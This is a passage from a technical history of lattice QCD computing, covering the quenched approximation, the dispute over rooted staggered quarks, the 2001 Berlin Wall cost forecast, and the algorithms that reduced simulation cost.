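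Gottlieb timed one trajectory of hybrid Monte Carlo on several generations of machine. It took 5.3 hours on 1,024 nodes of Cori, which had no GPUs, and 1.5 hours on 128 nodes of Perlmutter. An upgrade to Perlmutter's network then cut the time to 1.0 hour with the same processors. The network had been limiting the speed of the calculation, as it had in the Indiana cluster.

On a shared computer, other users can slow a group's work, a problem that a group with its own QCDOC did not have. Gottlieb's collaboration started one ensemble in 2014 and had finished about half of it by mid-2018. Work resumed in 2021, when Perlmutter was new and nearly empty, and went very fast until other users arrived, then slowed.

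The field's share of public computing is easier to give as a range than as a single percentage. Seven of the 11 heaviest users in the history of NERSC, the American centre that runs Perlmutter, work on lattice QCD. Grebe reports recent annual allocations of millions of node-hours on the largest machines. By Grebe's energy figures, a million node-hours on Frontier uses 2.6 gigawatt-hours, as much as the whole machine consumes in about four and a half days. A million node-hours is therefore a little over 1 per cent of Frontier's annual computing time, and a few million would be a few per cent.

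### Ten per cent of peak

The best purpose-built machines sustained 30 to 50 per cent of their peak speed on QCD, because their designers had matched the memory to the arithmetic. On commercial processors, programs for the most common type of quark typically reached about 10 per cent, because memory could not supply data fast enough. By Ishikawa's figures for 2008, the kernel needed about 3 bytes of data for every 64-bit operation, and a typical PC could supply less than 0.4. Even perfect code would have left the arithmetic units idle almost seven-eighths of the time.

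The mismatch persisted on later machines. Each node of Perlmutter's conventional processors can do 10.9 trillion 32-bit operations a second but fetch only 332 billion bytes. The Dirac matrix with a single source allows at most 2.5 operations per byte, which limits the node to 0.83 trillion operations a second, or 8 per cent of peak. Programmers could approach this limit but not exceed it without changing the algorithm. For decades, therefore, 10 per cent of peak was close to the best result available, even with careful programming.

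Grebe argues that two changes have removed the old limit. Programs now solve for many sources at once, and they use multigrid, an algorithm that handles the long-distance part of a solve on a coarser grid. Each point on the coarse grid carries large, dense matrices. With one source, the program reads a whole matrix to multiply a single vector and does about one operation per byte. With 16 sources, it does almost 13 operations per byte because it uses each matrix it reads for all 16. On the fine grid, the program works through small blocks that stay in the cache for several rounds of calculation.

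Grebe's qc library combines these methods. On a 32³×48 grid it reached 53 per cent of peak on a machine at Brookhaven, 29 per cent on Perlmutter's conventional processors and 24 per cent on a cluster at Fermilab. On a 64³×128 grid, which had to be divided among more processes, the figures fell to 47, 18 and 18 per cent.

The hardware accounts for part of the Brookhaven result. Peter Boyle, who had run many of the QCDOC benchmarks, specified the Brookhaven machine for lattice QCD, and it can fetch more than twice as many bytes per second as a Perlmutter node. The timings also exclude the time needed to set up multigrid for each configuration. This matters little in the measurement stage, where one configuration may need thousands of solves. In hybrid Monte Carlo the links change after every step, so each setup serves fewer solves and there are fewer sources to group together.

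### Hardware built for AI

GPU makers increasingly favour low-precision arithmetic, which suits AI, over the 64-bit arithmetic that scientific simulation has relied on. Aarts and colleagues warn that this could be a poor fit for lattice QCD. Rounding errors build up in sums over the whole grid and along hybrid Monte Carlo trajectories, and the problem worsens on larger grids.

The accept-or-reject test at the end of a trajectory depends on changes of less than one in the fictitious energy H, which is of the order of 10⁹ on a 64³×128 grid. A 32-bit number holds about seven digits, so it cannot represent a change in H smaller than several dozen. A 64-bit number holds about sixteen digits, which is more than enough.

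Most of the work can tolerate lower precision. The inner iterations of a mixed-precision solver need only a rough answer, and they could run very fast on AI hardware. Modern GPUs contain tensor cores, which multiply small dense matrices in low precision, and Grebe puts their speed at 10 to 100 times that of ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. The old form of the Dirac solve could not have made much use of them because memory was already too slow to keep the ordinary units busy. Multigrid with many sources turns much of the solve into dense matrix multiplication, which suits tensor cores. Grebe is now adding lower precision to qc and adapting it for GPUs, so the size of the gain on a complete calculation is still unknown.

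For the steps that do need 64 bits, software can emulate high precision by combining several low-precision operations. Aarts and colleagues consider this a possible solution, subject to thorough verification. Lattice physicists had met the problem before with the first Cell chip, which did 64-bit arithmetic about ten times more slowly than 32-bit. Its fast units also always rounded down, and Wettig warned that this rounding would bias a Monte Carlo simulation unless programmers corrected for it.

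Lattice groups now have less influence over the hardware than they had with QCDOC. Aarts and colleagues ask European computing centres to test proposed machines on real scientific programs before they buy, because peak speed is a poor guide to how fast lattice QCD will run. They also want the centres to keep a balanced share of computing time for other sciences as demand from AI grows.

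## 1981 to 2003: leaving out the quark loops

For most of the time that physicists designed their own computers, most of their large calculations used the quenched approximation, as Hamber and Parisi had in 1981.

### A constant in place of the determinant

The quenched approximation replaces the determinant, det M(U), with a constant, which cancels against the same constant in the normalising factor Z and leaves

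⟨O⟩ = (1/Z) ∫ dU O(U) exp(−S(U))

The quenched approximation leaves out sea quarks, the short-lived quark-antiquark pairs that physicists draw as closed loops. It keeps the valence quarks, which make up the hadron under study. These still move through the gluon field, and the program still carries out Dirac solves for them. Sharpe's 1998 review, *Progress in Lattice Gauge Theory*, defines the approximation as the limit in which the quark mass in the determinant goes to infinity while the valence quarks keep a finite mass. In nature the two masses are the same, so the quenched theory is unphysical. It also lacks a Hermitian Hamiltonian, which would guarantee real energies.

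Sea quarks partly screen a colour charge, much as the molecules of an insulator screen an electric one, and the amount of screening depends on distance. For three colours and n flavours of light quark, the constant b₀ in the law of asymptotic freedom becomes (33 − 2n)/(48π²). The numerator is 33 without sea quarks and 27 with three flavours, so the quenched coupling weakens about 22 per cent too fast as distance decreases. Tuning the coupling to be right at one distance therefore leaves it wrong at others.

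Leaving out the quark loops saved a great deal of computer time. Sharpe estimated the work needed to generate 100 independent configurations with two dynamical quarks at an eighth of the strange quark's mass, which is still about three times too heavy for up and down. With a lattice spacing of 0.1 fm, this would take 58 days on a machine sustaining one teraflops if the quarks were staggered, and at least ten times as long with an improved version of Wilson's quarks. IBM's GF11, which sustained about 6 gigaflops, finished an entire quenched calculation of the hadron masses in one year, but would have needed some 250 years to generate Sharpe's configurations with the improved Wilson quarks.

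### An error that more computing could not reveal

More computer time does not reduce the quenching error. With more configurations and finer grids, the result converges to the value for QCD without quark loops, which is a different theory from full QCD.

Some groups tried to estimate the error by setting the lattice spacing from several different measured quantities and quoting the spread in the results. DeGrand (2003), in *Lattice QCD at the End of 2003*, objected that this assumes the same inputs would give the same answer in quenched and full QCD, and "there is no reason for that to be true." Full QCD has a single correct lattice spacing, so a spread in its results points to flaws in the simulation. A spread in quenched QCD also shows that something is wrong, but all the answers may be wrong in the same direction.

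Sharpe warned that quenching errors have no universal size, so a group could not measure the error on one quantity and apply it to another.

### GF11: agreement within the errors

The first thorough test of quenching, also called the valence approximation, came in 1993 from Donald Weingarten, one of the pioneers of 1981, and four colleagues at IBM, including Butler and Chen. When they wrote *Hadron Mass Predictions of the Valence Approximation to Lattice QCD*, they knew of no earlier systematic attempt to extrapolate hadron masses in quark mass, lattice spacing and volume together.

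1. They calculated masses with quarks no lighter than about 0.3 times the strange quark's mass, because their solver became too slow below that and the statistical errors too large. The hadron masses lay close to straight lines in the quark mass, so they extended the lines down to the up and down quarks.
2. They did this on three grids, from 16³×32 to 30×32²×40 points, with spacings from about 0.14 to 0.07 fm and a box about 2.3 fm wide in each case. They then extrapolated in a straight line to zero spacing.
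3. They compared the 16³×32 grid with a 24³×32 grid at the same spacing and used the difference, less than 5 per cent, to correct for the finite box.

Butler and colleagues used the pion, rho and kaon masses as inputs. Eight other masses or combinations of masses, each divided by the rho mass, were within 6 per cent of experiment and within 1.6 times their statistical errors. They took this as confirmation of both QCD and the quenched approximation, because they thought quenched QCD was unlikely to match eight measured ratios and still differ much from the full theory.

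The errors were too large to support that second conclusion. The calculated nucleon-to-rho mass ratio was 1.219 ± 0.105, against a measured 1.222, and an error of nearly 9 per cent could hide a quenching effect of 5 or 10 per cent. The IBM group nevertheless reused the 6 per cent figure for glueballs, which are particles made of gluons alone. In *Glueball Mass Predictions of the Valence Approximation to Lattice QCD*, Chen, Sexton and colleagues used it to allow for a difference of up to 80 MeV between quenched and full QCD. DeGrand told students in 1996 that the accuracy of quenching was still an open question.

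### CP-PACS: errors small enough to see a difference

The CP-PACS group in Tsukuba set out to answer it. In a conference report, *CP-PACS Result for the Quenched Light Hadron Spectrum*, Aoki, Boyd and colleagues called greater accuracy the "next, and final, step within quenched QCD". They had about ten times as much computing power as any other group.

The final paper, *Quenched Light Hadron Spectrum*, published in 2000, used Wilson's original formulation for both gluons and quarks. The four grids ranged from 32³×56 points spaced 0.1 fm apart, with 800 configurations, to 64³×112 points spaced 0.05 fm apart, with 150. Each box was about 3 fm wide. The lightest quarks gave a pion-to-rho mass ratio of 0.4, compared with 0.5 for GF11 and 0.18 in nature. After extrapolation, the statistical errors were 1 to 3 per cent.

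For both calculations, the table gives the percentage by which each calculated mass exceeds or falls short of the measured one, with its statistical error. Both groups took the lattice spacing from the rho mass. GF11 used the kaon mass to fix the strange quark's mass, while CP-PACS tried first the kaon mass and then the mass of the phi, a meson made of a strange quark and a strange antiquark.

| Particle | GF11, kaon input | CP-PACS, kaon input | CP-PACS, phi input |
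|---|---|---|---|
| Kaon | input | input | +11.2 ± 2.0 |
| K* | +0.3 ± 1.4 | −4.2 ± 1.0 | −0.8 ± 0.3 |
| Phi | +0.5 ± 2.4 | −6.1 ± 1.3 | input |
| Nucleon | −0.2 ± 8.6 | −6.6 ± 2.7 | −6.6 ± 2.7 |
| Lambda | – | −8.6 ± 1.8 | −5.0 ± 1.2 |
| Xi | – | −8.7 ± 1.3 | −2.0 ± 0.6 |
| Delta | −0.6 ± 6.9 | +2.0 ± 2.8 | +2.0 ± 2.8 |
| Omega | +5.6 ± 4.5 | −6.7 ± 1.4 | −1.5 ± 0.6 |

No single value of the strange quark's mass gives the correct masses for all the strange hadrons. If the quark's mass is set using the kaon, most of the other strange hadrons come out too light. Using the phi instead improves most of them but makes the kaon 11 per cent too heavy.

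The underlying error is in the mass gap between the kaon and the K*, which contain the same quarks with their spins arranged differently. CP-PACS found a gap 10 to 16 per cent too small, depending on the input. One would expect a coupling that is too weak at short distances, where the force between spins acts, to shrink the gap.

The nucleon result is less certain, because its 6.6 per cent shortfall has a 2.7 per cent error and could still be partly chance. It also agrees with GF11, whose error was wide enough to cover both the measured mass and the CP-PACS value. Elsewhere the two quenched calculations differed by more than their stated errors, most clearly for the phi, the Omega and the Xi*, so some of GF11's agreement with experiment seems to have been luck.

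CP-PACS also found signs of a defect that theorists had predicted. In quenched QCD the square of the pion mass should follow

m_π² = A m_q [1 − δ ln(A m_q/Λ²) + …]

where m_q is the quark mass and A and Λ are constants. The δ term does not exist in full QCD. It arises because a heavier relative of the pion, the eta-prime, gets its extra mass from quark loops and stays as light as the pion without them. Aoki and colleagues found δ of about 0.1, which means that making the quarks ten times lighter distorts the ratio m_π²/m_q by roughly a fifth. As the quark mass goes to zero the distortion grows without limit. Simulating lighter valence quarks, normally the way to get closer to nature, thus made this error worse.

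Physicists disagreed about whether the quenched results were disappointing. A contemporary review, *Lattice Gauge Theory*, concluded that quenching worked "surprisingly well", given that it discarded every quark loop and still gave light hadron masses within about 10 per cent of their measured values. Sharpe drew a similar lesson, and added that the discrepancy with experiment was a useful check, because a correct calculation in the wrong theory should give wrong answers.

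The ambiguity did more harm for quantities that nobody could measure directly, such as the strange quark's mass, which theorists needed to predict the asymmetry between matter and antimatter in kaon decays. CP-PACS obtained 115 ± 2 MeV with the kaon as input and 143 ± 6 MeV with the phi, where the errors are statistical only. Calculations with dynamical quarks have since settled near 93 MeV.

### The comparison of 2003

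Four collaborations, HPQCD, UKQCD, MILC and Fermilab Lattice, then included the quark loops. *High-Precision Lattice QCD Confronts Experiment* (Davies, Follana and colleagues, 2003) used MILC ensembles with dynamical up, down and strange quarks at lattice spacings of about 1/8 and 1/11 fm. The lightest up and down quarks were still about three times too heavy, but light enough for a theory-guided extrapolation. An improved version of staggered quarks made these simulations feasible. Davies and colleagues estimated that it was 50 to 1,000 times more efficient than alternatives of similar accuracy.

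They fixed the five free parameters with five measured quantities and then calculated nine others:

- the decay constants of the pion and the kaon, which govern how fast these particles decay
- two combinations of hadron masses
- five gaps between energy levels of mesons made of a heavy quark and its antiquark

The nine results missed experiment by as much as 10 to 15 per cent when quark loops were left out, and by 20 to 30 per cent with other choices of input. Including the loops brought all nine into agreement with experiment to within errors of 3 per cent or less. CP-PACS had found the pion's decay constant 9 per cent too low and the kaon's 13 per cent too low, but both were now within 2.8 per cent of experiment.

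The problem was clearest in the strong coupling. The group set the lattice spacing from two different gaps between the energy levels of the upsilon, a bottom quark bound to its antiquark, and calculated the coupling at 6.3 GeV for each spacing.

| Sea quarks in the simulation | Spacing (fm) | Coupling, first gap | Coupling, second gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/8 | 0.177 | 0.168 |
| Up and down, half the strange mass | 1/8 | 0.211 | 0.206 |
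| Same, plus strange | 1/8 | 0.234 | 0.233 |
| Up and down, a fifth of the strange mass, plus strange | 1/8 | 0.234 | 0.234 |
| Same | 1/11 | 0.238 | 0.236 |

The two quenched values were ten standard deviations apart, a clear sign of error. But they differed by only 5 per cent, while both were about 25 per cent too low. Using the spread to estimate the quenching error would therefore have understated it by a factor of five, as DeGrand's objection implied. With all three sea quarks included, the two methods agreed to within 1 per cent. Converted to the usual reference energy of 91 GeV, the result was 0.121 ± 0.003, consistent with the world average at the time of 0.117 ± 0.002.

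Davies and colleagues chose the nine test quantities because they could calculate them reliably and experimenters had measured them to better than 1 per cent. That ruled out unstable particles such as the rho, which both the GF11 and CP-PACS groups had used to set their lattice spacing. The nucleon mass did not qualify on its own either, because extrapolating it to light quarks was not yet reliable. *The Physics of Charm*, a review of experimental results, also noted that the measurements came before the calculations.

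The decays of charmed mesons offered a stronger test, in which the calculation came before the measurement. Follana, Davies and colleagues (2007), in *High Precision determination of the π, K, D and Ds decay constants*, obtained decay constants of 207 ± 4 MeV for the D meson and 241 ± 3 MeV for the D_s, with errors about four times smaller than those of the experiments then available.

### The dispute over the fourth root

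The four copies of a staggered quark, called tastes, make each quark loop count four times. The MILC collaboration corrected for this in its ensembles by replacing the determinant with its fourth root, a step called rooting. In the continuum limit the four tastes are identical, so the determinant is the fourth power of the determinant for one quark and the root is exactly right. But simulations take the root at a nonzero lattice spacing, where gluons with wavelengths close to that spacing turn one taste into another, so the four differ slightly.

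Physicists disagreed for several years about whether rooting was legitimate. Dürr, in *Theoretical issues with staggered fermion simulations*, asked whether "staggered QCD" was really QCD or just a model of it. Sharpe (2006), in *Rooted staggered fermions*, explained that rooting would be worse than quenching if it led to the wrong continuum limit. Physicists had reason to expect quenched results to lie near those of QCD, but they would have no such reason for rooted results, and the agreement of 2003 would be a fluke.

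The main worry was locality, the requirement that points on the grid interact directly only with nearby points. Physicists rely on it when they argue that different lattice formulations lead to the same theory. Claude Bernard, Maarten Golterman and Yigal Shamir showed that a rooted theory with one taste per flavour cannot be local on a grid. If it were, raising its determinant to the fourth power would give a local theory with four identical tastes, and therefore fifteen equally light mesons. But that theory would also have to match the ordinary staggered theory, in which one of those mesons is light and the other fourteen are heavier by amounts proportional to a².

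The defenders had to show that the non-locality fades as the grid gets finer. Shamir averaged the quark field over larger and larger blocks of a very fine grid, until only a coarse grid of fixed spacing was left. He argued that the remaining differences between tastes shrink as the original grid gets finer, and that in the limit a local theory of a single taste emerges. His argument rested on unproven assumptions, though Sharpe considered them plausible and partly testable by simulation. Bernard worked out how the unequal tastes should distort meson masses at a given spacing. The 2007 review *Lattice gauge theory with staggered fermions* reported that simulation data fitted his formulas.

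Michael Creutz, who had run the first gauge-theory simulations, was the most persistent critic. He argued that rooted quarks behave wrongly when the mass of one flavour goes to zero. Bernard, Golterman, Shamir and Sharpe replied that this behaviour must appear if the continuum limit is correct, and that it affects only the surplus copies, so it does not disprove rooting. The critics were not satisfied, and *Comments on staggered fermions / Panel discussion* (2008) lists their arguments. They accepted that rooting was a good approximation but denied that it was QCD from first principles. They also predicted that it would give wrong results for "singlet" particles such as the eta-prime, and noted that Wilson's quarks were by then almost as fast to simulate.

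Sharpe judged rooted quarks "ugly" rather than "bad". They are unphysical on any grid but very probably give the right answer as the grid spacing goes to zero, provided that every quark mass is positive and none is close to zero, as is the case in real QCD. For dense matter, where the determinant is complex, the fourth root can also be ambiguous. Sharpe doubted that anyone would ever settle the question completely, and recommended checking any result from one type of quark against another. Rooted quarks are still in use, and a calculation published in 2025 applied them to the eta-prime.

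Here again physicists needed more than additional computing. They could use finer rooted ensembles to check whether the tastes were converging, but they also needed a theoretical argument and results from other formulations.

### What the quenched years were good for

The usual defence of quenching is that it trained the field. In 1993 Butler and colleagues listed among their aims developing techniques for extrapolating the full theory too. Their project also produced algorithms fast enough that, by the end, they could have repeated the year's work in under four months on the same machine. CP-PACS showed how to take a whole spectrum to the continuum limit with errors of a few per cent. The theory of quenching's side effects also proved useful. The 2003 group applied a version of it to simulations in which sea and valence quarks had different masses, which let them vary the valence masses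 on each ensemble with much less computation than generating a new ensemble would take.

This defence is sound for methods, and Sharpe's estimates suggest there was little alternative before the late 1990s. But it does not justify treating quenched results as predictions with small errors, as the strange quark's mass shows.

Researchers still use quenched simulations to test new methods because they take relatively little computation. *Gradient Flow for the Jet Transport Coefficient* (2026) is a quenched benchmark, and *Lattice QCD Study of Anomalous Transport Phenomena in Strongly Interacting Matter* (2025) uses the approximation as a test case before moving to full QCD.

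## 2001 to 2009: the predicted cost wall and the algorithms that moved it

Rooted staggered quarks had made simulations with quark loops feasible, but many physicists distrusted the method and wanted the same results from Wilson's quarks. A panel at the 2001 annual lattice conference in Berlin tried to estimate how much computing that would take.

The best-known answer came from Akira Ukawa, who based it on runs by two Japanese collaborations, CP-PACS and JLQCD. Their experience was discouraging. Ukawa (2002), in *Present and Future of Lattice QCD*, reports that CP-PACS needed 199 days for its quenched calculation and 415 days for one with dynamical up and down quarks, although the largest quenched grid had 44 times as many points. The cost formula, for two dynamical quarks of equal mass, was

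cost = 2.8 × (N/1000) × (0.6 / (m_π/m_ρ))⁶ × (L/3 fm)⁵ × (0.1 fm/a)⁷ teraflops-years

Here N is the number of independent configurations, L is the width of the box and a is the lattice spacing. The ratio of the pion mass to the rho mass, m_π/m_ρ, is a proxy for the quark mass. It is 0.6 for quarks about half as heavy as the strange quark, and 0.18 in nature. A teraflops-year is the number of operations a machine performs in a year at a sustained one teraflops, about 3×10¹⁹.

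With every bracket equal to one, a thousand configurations take 2.8 teraflops-years. CP-PACS sustained 0.2 teraflops on such work, so it would have needed 14 years. Changing the mass ratio to its value in nature multiplies the computation required by about 1,400, to 3,800 teraflops-years, or 19,000 years on CP-PACS. Lüscher quotes a version of the formula that uses only the pion mass, which gives 3.3 teraflops-years per configuration at 140 MeV, or 3,300 for a thousand. Onogi (2009), in *Recent Progress in Lattice QCD*, puts the same target at "more than 600", which is true, but the formula gives about six times that.

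Halving the lattice spacing multiplies the required computation by 2⁷, or 128. The required computation rises almost vertically when plotted against the mass ratio as the quarks get lighter, and physicists named the plot the Berlin Wall.

### Where the powers come from

Ukawa fitted the formula to timings rather than deriving it, but a rough accounting reproduces its exponents. The accounting uses the rule that the square of the pion mass is proportional to the quark mass, so the sixth power of the pion mass is proportional to the cube of the quark mass.

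| Source of the cost | Power of L | Power of 1/a | Power of 1/(quark mass) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of grid sites | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Iterations in each Dirac solve | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Smaller steps along the trajectory | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Longer correlation between configurations | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 5 | 7 | 3 |

The number of solver iterations grows as one over a·m, the quark mass in lattice units, so both finer grids and lighter quarks increase it. Steps must be smaller on a larger grid because the accept-or-reject test depends on the error in the total fictitious energy, and more sites contribute more error. Light quarks also require smaller steps because they exert stronger and less steady forces on the links.

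The last row accounts for the correlation between successive configurations, which means a program has to run many trajectories before it gets an independent one. In runs that Lippert described in *Cost of QCD simulations with n_f = 2 dynamical Wilson fermions*, the correlation lasted about 19 trajectories at a mass ratio of 0.81 and 50 at 0.57, though the second run also used a larger grid.

### How solid the forecast was

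The panel's estimates of the computing required differed. Lippert estimated 260 teraflops-years for 200 configurations at a spacing of 0.05 fm and a mass ratio of 0.4, in a box 3.2 fm wide. Ukawa's formula gives about 1,100 teraflops-years for the same target. In Lippert's runs, the computing required grew as the inverse pion mass to the power 2.8 at one value of the coupling and 4.3 at another, so extrapolating to light quarks was risky.

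Farchioni, Gebert and colleagues (2002), in *On the price of light quarks*, pointed out that the Berlin estimates came from simulations with fairly heavy quarks. They tested a different algorithm at quark masses down to a fifth of the strange quark's, on small grids with a very coarse spacing of 0.27 fm. The work needed for an independent value of the average plaquette (the product of links around the smallest square) grew as the inverse square of the quark mass. For an independent value of the pion mass, the inverse power was only about 1.5. Their projections of the computing work were lower than most of those from Berlin.

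The outlook was already much better for staggered quarks. Gottlieb told the Berlin panel that 400 configurations at a spacing of 0.045 fm, with three dynamical quarks and the lightest at a fifth of the strange quark's mass, would take 10 to 40 teraflops-years. Ukawa's formula gives roughly 1,500 teraflops-years for Wilson quarks in a similar box with a pion of about 300 MeV, even with only two dynamical quarks. Gottlieb also found that, because Dirac solves no longer dominated the program, halving the light quark mass multiplied the running time by 2.4 rather than the traditional rule's 4. According to Gottlieb, the estimate surprised many in the audience.

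The wall was therefore partly a result of Wilson's formulation of quarks and the programs people used to simulate it. It still mattered to the whole field because results from staggered quarks needed an independent check. Lüscher concluded in 2002 that existing methods would allow only limited progress, and he called for a significant investment in purely technical research.

### Splitting the determinant by mass

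Much of the computation in standard hybrid Monte Carlo was unnecessary. The algorithm needed a new Dirac solve at every step along a trajectory, and the steps had to be short enough to follow the strongest and fastest-changing part of the quarks' force. That part comes mostly from short distances and is easy to compute. The long-distance part is weak and changes slowly, but it requires the computationally demanding solve. A program that could separate the two would need far fewer of these demanding solves.

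Martin Hasenbusch proposed a simple way to separate them in 2001. One picks a heavier quark mass m_h and writes the determinant for the light mass m as

det M†M(m) = [det M†M(m) / det M†M(m_h)] × det M†M(m_h)

This factorization is exact. Each factor gets its own auxiliary (pseudofermion) field. The heavy factor produces most of the force, but its solves are quick. The ratio needs solves at the light mass, but if the two masses are close, the ratio is close to one and its force is small. Programs often use a chain of masses, each a little heavier than the last.

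Hasenbusch wanted weaker forces so that the steps could be longer, which reduces the step-size entry in the table. Early tests found a speed-up of only about a factor of two, according to Lüscher's *Lattice QCD with light Wilson quarks* (2005). Groups achieved much larger gains when they also gave each force its own step size.

### Several time steps for several forces

James Sexton and Donald Weingarten had published the necessary integration scheme in 1992. A program updates the momenta often for a strong force and rarely for a weak one, choosing the steps so that step size times force is about the same for each:

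ε₀F₀ ≈ ε₁F₁ ≈ ε₂F₂

If the gluon force is 24 times stronger than the light-quark force, the program can compute it 24 times as often. That adds little to the running time because the gluon force requires no Dirac solve.

Weingarten's scheme had been of limited use while the quark force was computed as a single piece. Combined with mass splitting, it made hybrid Monte Carlo about ten times faster, according to Ishikawa. An improved integration formula, which uses two force evaluations per step but conserves energy better, increased the speed by about another 50 per cent in tests. Neither idea needed a faster machine, and Weingarten's had been in print for more than a decade before groups made full use of it with light quarks.

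### Domain decomposition

Martin Lüscher separated the forces by distance instead of mass. The idea goes back to the nineteenth-century mathematician Hermann Schwarz, who split a complicated region into simpler overlapping pieces and solved the equations on each piece alternately.

1. The program divides the grid into blocks up to about 1 fm wide, coloured alternately black and white like a chessboard.
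2. It factorises the determinant exactly into one determinant for each block and a remainder R that links the blocks: det M = (Π det M_block) × det R.
3. It computes the force from each block separately. A quark confined to a small block cannot have a very long wavelength, so the block matrices have no very small eigenvalues and the solves stay easy even when the quark is light.
4. It computes the force from R, which needs solves on the whole grid, only at long intervals. This force is weak because it depends on a quark travelling from a block's edge to the link in question, and that contribution falls off steeply with distance.
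5. During a trajectory it changes only links inside the blocks. Afterwards it shifts the whole pattern by a random amount, so that every link gets its turn.

In Lüscher's tests, the gluon force was about four times the block force, and the block force was more than six times the force from R. The method also suited clusters of ordinary PCs, whose slow networks had limited their performance, because each processor could work on its own blocks most of the time without exchanging data.

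Lüscher measured the computing work as the number of whole-grid solves needed for one independent configuration. Earlier runs with standard hybrid Monte Carlo needed about 5,500 at a pion mass of 420 MeV, 9,400 at 398 MeV and 29,000 at 255 MeV. The new algorithm needed 300 to 800, with no clear dependence on the quark mass down to a sixth of the strange quark's. At face value, that is 7 to 18 times fewer solves at 420 MeV and at least 36 times fewer at 255 MeV. However, the grids and spacings differed, and the correlation times behind these figures are uncertain by 20 to 50 per cent. Lüscher warned that it was "almost certainly a meaningless statement" to call one algorithm five times faster than another without further qualification.

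The flat result matters more than any single ratio because the number of solves combines two rows of the table, step size and correlation, which had each contributed one power of the inverse quark mass. Over the range tested, both powers had disappeared, and only the one from the solver's iterations remained.

The Dirac matrix for Wilson's quarks also has no guaranteed lower bound on its eigenvalues, so one that happened to fall near zero could make the force very large and destabilize the simulation. *Light dynamical fermions on the lattice* (Giusti 2006) reviewed measurements showing that the smallest eigenvalue fluctuates by about a/√V, where a is the lattice spacing and V is the space-time volume of the box. At a spacing of 0.072 fm and a width of 2.4 fm, this fluctuation is only 1.7 MeV. A larger box takes more computation, but it made the simulation more stable, and 2.4 fm was more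 than enough for a pion of 300 MeV.

### Rational hybrid Monte Carlo

Michael Clark and Anthony Kennedy's version of the algorithm, rational hybrid Monte Carlo, splits the determinant into equal roots:

det M†M = [det (M†M)^(1/n)]ⁿ

Each of the n factors gets its own pseudofermion field. By a simple estimate, the largest force with one field is proportional to the condition number κ, the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of M†M. With n fields, it is proportional to n·κ^(1/n). If κ is 10,000, using two fields instead of one reduces the estimated force by a factor of 50, so the program can take longer steps.

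A computer cannot easily take the root of a matrix with millions of rows, so the program approximates the inverse root as a sum of simple fractions:

(M†M)^(−1/n) ≈ Σ α_j / (M†M + β_j)

Each term requires solving an ordinary linear system. The terms with the smallest β_j are the hardest to solve, but their coefficients α_j are also small, so their forces are weak and the program can use long time steps for them.

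Rational hybrid Monte Carlo reduced the prefactor by allowing longer steps, but it was originally designed to simulate fractional powers of the determinant. Standard hybrid Monte Carlo handles quarks in equal-mass pairs. Simulating a single strange quark requires the square root of det M†M, and rooted staggered quarks require other fractional powers. Rational hybrid Monte Carlo approximates all of these powers, and if the approximation is accurate enough, the results have no step-size bias.

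### Deflation and adaptive multigrid

These methods reduced the number of slow solves. Each solve still took longer as the quarks got lighter, because the Dirac matrix then has many small eigenvalues. The quark-field patterns that correspond to these eigenvalues, called low modes, are the part of the solution that converges most slowly.

Deflation removes the low modes and treats them separately. The obvious method is to compute every low mode, but both their number and the size of each one grow in proportion to the volume. Doubling the width of the box in all four dimensions therefore multiplies the work by 16², or 256.

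In 2007 Lüscher found a way round this, which Del Debbio (2015) explains in *Recent progress in simulations of gauge theories on the lattice*. Within a small region, the low modes look much alike. Lüscher took 12 of 48 low modes, cut them into blocks about 0.3 fm wide, and recombined the pieces with different weights in each block. These combinations reproduced the other 36 modes with a shortfall of only 3 to 6 per cent.

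A program can exploit this as follows.

1. It prepares about twenty fields that consist mainly of low modes. Rough approximations are good enough, and the number needed does not grow with the volume.
2. It cuts each field into blocks of 4⁴ points. On a 32³×64 grid this gives 8,192 blocks with twenty pieces each, or about 164,000 pieces in total.
3. It works out how the Dirac matrix acts on these pieces alone. The result is a "little" Dirac matrix with 164,000 rows, against 25 million for the full one.
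4. It uses the little matrix to solve for the low modes, and an ordinary iterative solver for the rest.

On a grid of that size with a spacing of 0.08 fm, the deflated solver was more than ten times faster than a standard one at the smallest quark masses tested, with a smaller gain at larger masses. Deflation thus addressed the last power of the quark mass remaining in the cost. In Jansen's plot, the cost of a whole simulation barely changes with the quark mass until the mass falls below about 5 MeV, but the curve is based on measurements at 20 MeV and above.

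Adaptive multigrid uses the same property of the low modes. In engineering problems, multigrid methods work when the errors that are slowest to remove are smooth, because averaging neighbouring points then transfers them to a coarser grid. In lattice QCD the random gluon field makes these errors jagged, so simple averaging fails. The adaptive version first runs the solver to find the errors it removes slowly, then builds the coarse grid from them. It can repeat this on a still coarser grid. By 2008 Ishikawa had reported that the method worked for Wilson's quarks.

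Boyle (2023) credits multigrid with overcoming the slowdown for Wilson quarks, at least in the measurement stage, in *Advances in algorithms for solvers and gauge generation*. The setup work remains a significant burden in gauge generation. Multigrid for staggered and domain-wall quarks was still difficult in 2023, and American lattice groups had begun a five-year project partly to develop it. Staggered quarks, the choice that needed less computing in 2001, therefore benefited less from multigrid.

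### The revised formula

Jansen's 2008 review, which helped to popularise the story of the wall, gave a new cost formula:

cost = k × (20 MeV/m)^(1 to 2) × (L/3 fm)^(4 to 5) × (0.1 fm/a)^(4 to 6) teraflops-years

Here m is the quark mass itself. The prefactor k is of order 1 for Wilson quarks with mass splitting or domain decomposition, and of order 0.01 for staggered quarks with the rational algorithm. Jansen stressed that the exponents were only a guideline.

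A comparison with 2001 requires the same number of configurations, but Jansen's formula does not specify a number. Giusti's formula gives the computation needed per 100 configurations for the domain-decomposition runs on which Jansen's formula was based. It has powers of 1, 5 and 6 and a prefactor of 0.03 for Wilson's original quarks or 0.05 for an improved version. For 1,000 configurations the prefactors become 0.3 and 0.5, which fits Jansen's "order 1". Jansen's plots of the computation needed are also for 1,000 configurations, so the natural reading is that the formula is too.

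The table compares the 2001 formula, in Lüscher's version, with Giusti's formula for improved Wilson quarks. Both columns are for 1,000 configurations in a 3 fm box with a lattice spacing of 0.1 fm. The conversion between pion and quark masses assumes that the up and down quark masses in nature average 3.4 MeV.

| Pion mass (MeV) | 2001 formula (teraflops-years) | 2006 formula (teraflops-years) | Reduction |
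|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.6 | 0.21 | 7 times |
| 400 | 6.1 | 0.34 | 18 times |
| 300 | 34 | 0.60 | 57 times |
| 200 | 390 | 1.3 | 290 times |
| 140 | 3,300 | 2.7 | 1,200 times |

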